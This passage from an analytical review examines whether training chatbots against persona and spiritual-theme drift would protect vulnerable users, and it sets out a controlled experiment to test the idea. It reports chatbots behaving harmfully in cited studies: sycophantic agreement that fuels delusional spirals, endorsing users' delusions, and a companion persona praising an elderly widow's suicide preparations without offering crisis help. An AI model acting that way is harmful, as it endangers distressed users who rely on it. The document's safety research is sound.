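Consciousness was the most common topic for the two models from May 2025 but not for the three later ones. A companion summary of the card's welfare chapter, *Section 5*, also reports less spiritual behaviour for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

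The figures for Opus 4 look much lower than those from May 2025, when Anthropic reported that 90 to 100 percent of conversations turned to consciousness. The two numbers probably measure different things, since a conversation can turn to consciousness without it being the main topic. The 35 percent is therefore not good evidence that Opus 4 had changed.

The later models also still tended to settle on a favourite theme, though the theme changed. About half of Mythos Preview's conversations were mainly about uncertainty, and around half of Haiku 4.5's were about the conversation itself.

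Spiritual talk didn't disappear from every later Claude model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after Opus 4 and before Opus 4.6, was among the models that reached the spiritual phases in the tests for *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. The drop may have come with models after Sonnet 4.5, or the results may differ because the tests used different prompts and ways of grading.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it deliberately trained Claude to avoid these themes. The change could instead be a side effect of training on Claude's constitution, of work to reduce sycophancy, or of new training data. For instance, Mythos Preview's interest in uncertainty might come from training to be honest about what it doesn't know, but that is a guess.

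### Evidence of transfer to vulnerable users

No published study seems to have trained a model against thematic drift and then tested whether it treated distressed users more safely. The claim that such training would make models safer for these users therefore depends on indirect evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted into spiritual themes when talking to itself, yet it had the lowest score for concerning behaviour of the nine chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested with simulated vulnerable users. A model can therefore be comparatively safe with vulnerable users and still tend towards spiritual talk.

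One test had no human or simulated patient, and the other lasted at most ten replies, so Sonnet 4.5 might have become less safe if a vulnerable user had talked to it for long enough to reach those themes. The result also doesn't show whether removing the themes would have made it even safer.

The Mythos models provide a weaker hint. Mythos Preview showed less spiritual behaviour than earlier models, but Anthropic later acknowledged that Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. These are different models, and other changes in training could explain the regression.

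A developer could test the claim directly by training one copy of a model to avoid spiritual themes and leaving another unchanged. Both copies could then answer the same messages from real users in *DelusionEval*, with short and long conversation histories. If training against the themes protects vulnerable users, the trained copy should discourage self-harm more often, and that rate should fall less as the history gets longer.

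## Competing explanations and what persona training would reach

Training a model to avoid spiritual themes can protect a distressed user only if those themes, or whatever produces them, also cause the unsafe replies. Persona drift is one of at least seven possible causes of an unsafe reply late in a conversation. A long conversation may also contain an unsafe reply simply because it contains many replies.

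### More replies, more chances to fail

Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply 0.5 percent of the time, and that this rate never changes. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation of n replies is

1 − 0.995^n

If every reply has the same independent 0.5 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 5 percent over 10 replies and about 63 percent over 200. Someone who looked only at the conversations that went wrong would find a disproportionate number of long ones and might conclude that the safeguards had worn down, even though the 200th reply is exactly as safe as the first.

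If exposure is the explanation, starting a new chat doesn't lower the total risk. Twenty chats of 10 replies together carry the same 63 percent risk as one chat of 200, whereas persona drift should reset with each new chat.

Real failures probably cluster, so the true chance of at least one would be somewhat lower. Exposure also can't explain why GPT-5.4's failure rate per reply rose when Moore and colleagues gave it a longer history, because exposure leaves that rate unchanged.

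Persona training would reduce this risk only by lowering the failure rate. Halving the rate to 0.25 percent would still leave a 39 percent chance of at least one unsafe reply in 200.

The other causes make different predictions:

| Cause | Prediction | Would persona-stability training help? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona drift | Unsafe replies come with a move away from the Assistant persona, and ease when the user returns to ordinary tasks | Yes |
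| Fading instructions | Safeguards written in the system prompt fail first, and repeating them restores them | Partly, if training replaces the instruction |
| The model's own concessions | Replacing earlier bad replies improves later ones | Only if the model learns to contradict its earlier replies |
| Sycophancy | The model gives in early, and more often when the user insists | Not if the persona is agreeable |
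| Failed risk recognition | Indirect signs of danger get worse replies than explicit ones, at any length | Little |
| Training on short exchanges | Failures rise once a conversation is longer than the training examples, whatever its subject | Only through the long conversations it uses |
| Permissive rules | The reply is as likely early as late, and passes the developer's own tests | No |

### Causes that build up during a conversation

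There is good causal evidence for persona drift, because Lu and colleagues improved a model's replies in three conversations by capping its activations while keeping every user message the same. But their regression suggests that how far a model has drifted depends mostly on the latest user message, so drift should largely reverse when the user changes the subject. If replies keep getting worse while the user's messages grow milder, as in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, something other than drift is probably contributing.

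One possible explanation is that the system prompt's instructions fade as a conversation grows. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the text before it, so the system prompt has to share that attention with more and more text. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), which found that models depart from their instructions within eight rounds, proposes a repair called split-softmax that needs no retraining. It increases the system prompt's share of attention by raising it to a power between 0 and 1, then scales down the attention to everything else so that the total stays the same. With a power of 0.5, for example, a 4 percent share becomes 20 percent.

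According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Robinette and colleagues (2026) also found, in later work, that several kinds of model follow instructions less well as conversations get longer. Patel and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the attention mechanism, which they say cannot strengthen its focus on a task as distractions accumulate.

If fading instructions were the main cause, a reminder late in the chat should help, but it could also help for other reasons. The identity reminder in *ContextEcho* improved models' compliance with strict formatting rules by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of persona improved it just as much.

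The model's own replies can also help it keep following an instruction. In one test for *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, good earlier replies seemed to help models respect easily overlooked constraints by restating them. The benefit disappeared when the researchers removed those replies.

A model's bad replies can make its later replies worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this on ordinary tasks such as maths problems and database queries. They gave five models the details of a task over several messages, then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but with every earlier model reply replaced by "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail.

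The researchers also checked whether the shorter history explained the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The average gain was 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.069 for the short replacements. The content of the earlier replies therefore mattered, and their length explained very little of the gain.

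No one in these tests was in distress, and some of the changes were probably due to chance, since repeated runs didn't always give the same result. Still, the result supports the idea that a model's own concessions shape its later replies, so persona training that rewarded only consistency could make the problem worse.

### Causes present from the first message

A user can spiral into delusion even if the chatbot's behavior stays the same throughout the conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between two hypotheses and talks for 100 rounds with a bot that is sycophantic at a fixed rate. Across 10,000 simulated conversations at each rate, catastrophic spirals became more common as the rate rose, and happened in half of the conversations when the bot was always sycophantic. Because the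 bot never drifted, making it more stable would not have prevented these spirals.

In real models, sycophancy may also increase as the user keeps talking. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that when users offered no evidence, models gave in to them on medical questions in 1.99 percent of single-message trials and 8.69 percent of multi-turn trials. The longer trials may have given the models more chances to give in, which could explain some of the increase. Fake sources had opposite effects in the two settings, so a test that used only single messages would have got the direction wrong for multi-turn trials. With several fake sources, the rate rose to 3.08 percent in single messages but fell to 5.67 percent in multi-turn trials.

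Attachment needs to be measured separately. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that encourage one-sided emotional bonds, separates this behaviour from sycophancy. A model can agree with a wrong maths answer without encouraging attachment, and it can push for a closer bond than the user wanted without agreeing with anything false.

Models can also fail to recognize risk as early as the first message. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), models had an 85 percent chance of acknowledging risk in their first reply when the user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only a 27 percent chance when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The odds of acknowledgment then rose by about 62 percent every two turns as users disclosed more, which is the opposite of safeguard degradation.

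In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, four of the 15 models (two versions of Gemini, one of Claude and one of DeepSeek) never treated the user's decline as a clinical problem during the 30-day script. They became more emotionally supportive as he got worse.

Noticing danger isn't enough either. GPT-5.1 Instant settled on a clinical view of the same user by day 21 but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave that advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days, although the researchers thought Haiku did so too early.

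*Lost in Delusion* measured this gap between noticing and acting. When asked to assess distress late in the conversations, models rated it as at least moderate nearly as often for delusional users (88 to 99 percent of the time) as for users who were only distressed (94 to 100 percent). But one small model, OLMo-3-7B, directed delusional users towards help in only 8.3 percent of its late replies, compared with 37.2 percent for users who were only distressed. The more consecutive replies in which a model accepted a delusional premise, the less likely it was to intervene.

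Telling the weaker models to assess the user's distress before replying didn't solve this, but they endorsed delusions less when they were asked to assess whether the user was delusional and then given guidance on how to respond. *AI Psychosis* (2026) similarly found that delusion-related language grew much less over a conversation when the chatbot's replies took account of a running estimate of the user's delusions. Neither remedy depends on the chatbot's persona.

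Another possible cause is that developers do much of their safety training on short exchanges. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which two reward models score each prompt and final response, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A prompt can include earlier messages, so OpenAI may have included long conversations. But a model that has seen few of them in safety training may not follow that training when it writes its 200th reply.

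This explanation complicates any test of persona training. Training a model to keep its character over a whole conversation requires long example conversations, so safer replies afterwards might come from the length of the examples and have little to do with character. OpenAI's October 2025 update reportedly made long chats safer, with no mention of a persona.

Finally, the model's rules may permit the reply. The same OpenAI paper describes a revised policy on crime. Models used to refuse any prompt that came too close to asking for instructions, but they can now give general information as long as it doesn't make a harmful act materially easier. The Raine family alleges a comparable loosening of the rules on self-harm.

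The way OpenAI combines its two scores also matters:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A safe but unhelpful reply might score 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while a very helpful reply with a minor violation might score 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so training would favour the second reply. Yuan and colleagues limit this problem by also counting a refusal as helpful if it gives reasons and offers good alternatives. But if a developer's rules or rewards favour a bad reply, persona training would make the model give that reply more reliably.

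### Thematic drift and danger in contrasting cases

The last premise in the argument for persona training was that training against thematic drift protects vulnerable users. If so, the themes and the danger should usually increase and decrease together.

A chatbot can rarely endorse delusions and still often talk about metaphysics, as GPT-5.4 did when Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations. In stretches chosen because the original chatbot had brought up metaphysical themes, GPT-5.4 still did so in 41.1 percent of its replies. In stretches chosen because the original had endorsed a delusion, GPT-5.4 endorsed one in only 1.2 percent, compared with 85.4 percent for the original. The two GPT-5.4 figures come from different conversations, and some of the metaphysical replies probably followed the user's lead.

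The smallest Qwen model showed the reverse. It raised metaphysical themes in 20.8 percent of replies, the lowest rate of any model tested, and also discouraged self-harm least often, in 5.7 percent, compared with 70 percent for GPT-5.4.

Across all 18 model settings in the study's tables, those that raised the themes less often discouraged self-harm slightly more often, with a correlation of about −0.3. But without the four GPT-5.4 settings, the correlation is about +0.3. There are too few models for either correlation to be strong evidence, and together they give little reason to expect that removing the themes would make a model respond better to a suicidal user.

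A conversation can also become dangerous while staying on one theme. If a user asks the same medical question five times until the chatbot agrees, the theme has not changed, so training against thematic drift would have nothing to correct.

The two do sometimes occur together. In *Lost in Delusion*, models reinforced harm most when the user held spiritual or messianic delusions. But the simulated users already held those beliefs, so even a model trained never to raise spirituality would have had to respond to it. The Habib family's allegations fit the premise better, because the family says ChatGPT introduced the darker philosophy itself.

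A persona can also stay stable and still be dangerous. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested publicly available companion chatbots, with a language model playing the users. In one conversation, an elderly widow disclosed preparations for suicide over three consecutive messages. A persona called Friend responded warmly throughout and called what she had done "loving" and "practical". It stayed in character but only partly recognised the risk, and it never gave her a crisis resource in the 20 turns. In another conversation with the same persona, a content filter stepped in only at turn 18, and the conversation then resumed.

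Friend was a companion character, not a default Assistant, but default Assistants also differ in character. Lu and colleagues found that Llama's Assistant was closest to traits such as patient, diplomatic and supportive, while Gemma's was closest to calm and methodical, so the same stability training would preserve different habits in each model. If a supportive Assistant tends to agree too much, the training would preserve that tendency too.

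### The best case for persona training

Supporters of persona training can accept most of this. Their concern is the character behind the replies, so they don't have to claim that spiritual talk is dangerous. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant persona. On this view, thematic drift is at most a sign that the model has moved away from that persona.

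They can also point to Lu and colleagues' capping experiments, in which the same models gave better replies to the same messages without crisis training or any other change to their weights. The models must already have been able to respond more safely, and something in the conversation had kept them from doing so. *Lost in Delusion* similarly suggests that models can intervene with delusional users but need a clear trigger.

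Training on specific failures also covers only the failures that developers thought of. A model that has learned to be an honest, caring assistant with firm limits might handle a situation nobody anticipated, such as a new kind of delusion about AI. Its character could also help it stop agreeing with a user after it has already made concessions, because its reason to stop wouldn't depend on the earlier conversation.

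Lu and colleagues say that developers need both to construct a good persona and to stabilise it, so there is no reason to stabilise a persona that is too agreeable.

This is a good argument for including persona training among a developer's safeguards, but a much weaker one for relying on it. The capping evidence on vulnerable users is thin, and the argument depends on the persona already noticing indirect danger and knowing when to disagree. Developers may have to teach those skills with the same crisis conversations they would use if persona drift were not a concern. Stability training could then help the model keep using those skills, but it wouldn't replace teaching them.

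### A direct test

A developer could test the premise about thematic drift with four copies of one model:

- **Untrained:** the original model, with the same amount of extra training on unrelated conversations, so that further training alone can't explain a difference.
- **Theme-trained:** trained on long, ordinary conversations to avoid introducing spiritual or other unrequested themes.
- **Crisis-trained:** trained on long conversations with people in distress, including people who reveal danger indirectly.
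- **Both:** given both kinds of training.

The developer would test each copy in short conversations of perhaps 5 replies and long ones of perhaps 200, which makes eight groups. Every conversation would end with a message from a user at risk, and all eight groups would get the same set of final messages. Clinicians who didn't know which copy had replied would judge only the last reply, so that long conversations wouldn't look worse just because they contain more replies that could fail.

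The copies should also receive identical histories, written in advance. Otherwise the simulated user would react to each copy differently, and the final messages would not be comparable. *Lost in Delusion* acknowledges this problem in its own tests of remedies and suggests replaying fixed histories. A second round with live simulated users could show whether better early replies keep a conversation from becoming dangerous.

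Suppose 20 percent of the untrained copy's final replies in long conversations are unsafe, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 10 percent. For a two-sided test at the usual 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power, the number of conversations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)²

n = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196

About 200 conversations per group would be enough, or 1,600 across all eight groups. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

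The conversations have to be independent. Two hundred conversations with 20 simulated users, 10 each, contain less information than 200 with different users, because conversations with the same user tend to go the same way. If the correlation within each user were 0.1, the developer would need about 380 conversations per group instead of 200. The real logs behind *DelusionEval* come from only 18 people, so the developer could use them to check the result but not as the whole test.

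Detecting smaller effects takes many more conversations. For a model that fails only 5 percent of the time, detecting a fall to 2.5 percent takes about 900 per group. Showing that training reduces the extra risk of long conversations is also harder than showing that it reduces risk in general. If the untrained copy's failure rate rose from 10 to 20 percent with length and a trained copy's stayed at 10, the test would need about 340 conversations in each of four groups, short and long conversations with each copy.

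The comparison between the theme-trained and untrained copies matters most. If theme training removes the unrequested themes but leaves the rate of unsafe final replies about the same, the premise is wrong, at least for that model. If the rate falls about as much as it does with crisis training, the premise is much better supported. The copy with both kinds of training would show whether theme training adds anything once a model has learned to handle a crisis.

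A fifth copy, trained to keep the whole Assistant persona and not just to avoid certain themes, would test the broader claim that Lu and colleagues' work supports. For a fair comparison, its training conversations should be as long as those for the crisis-trained copy.
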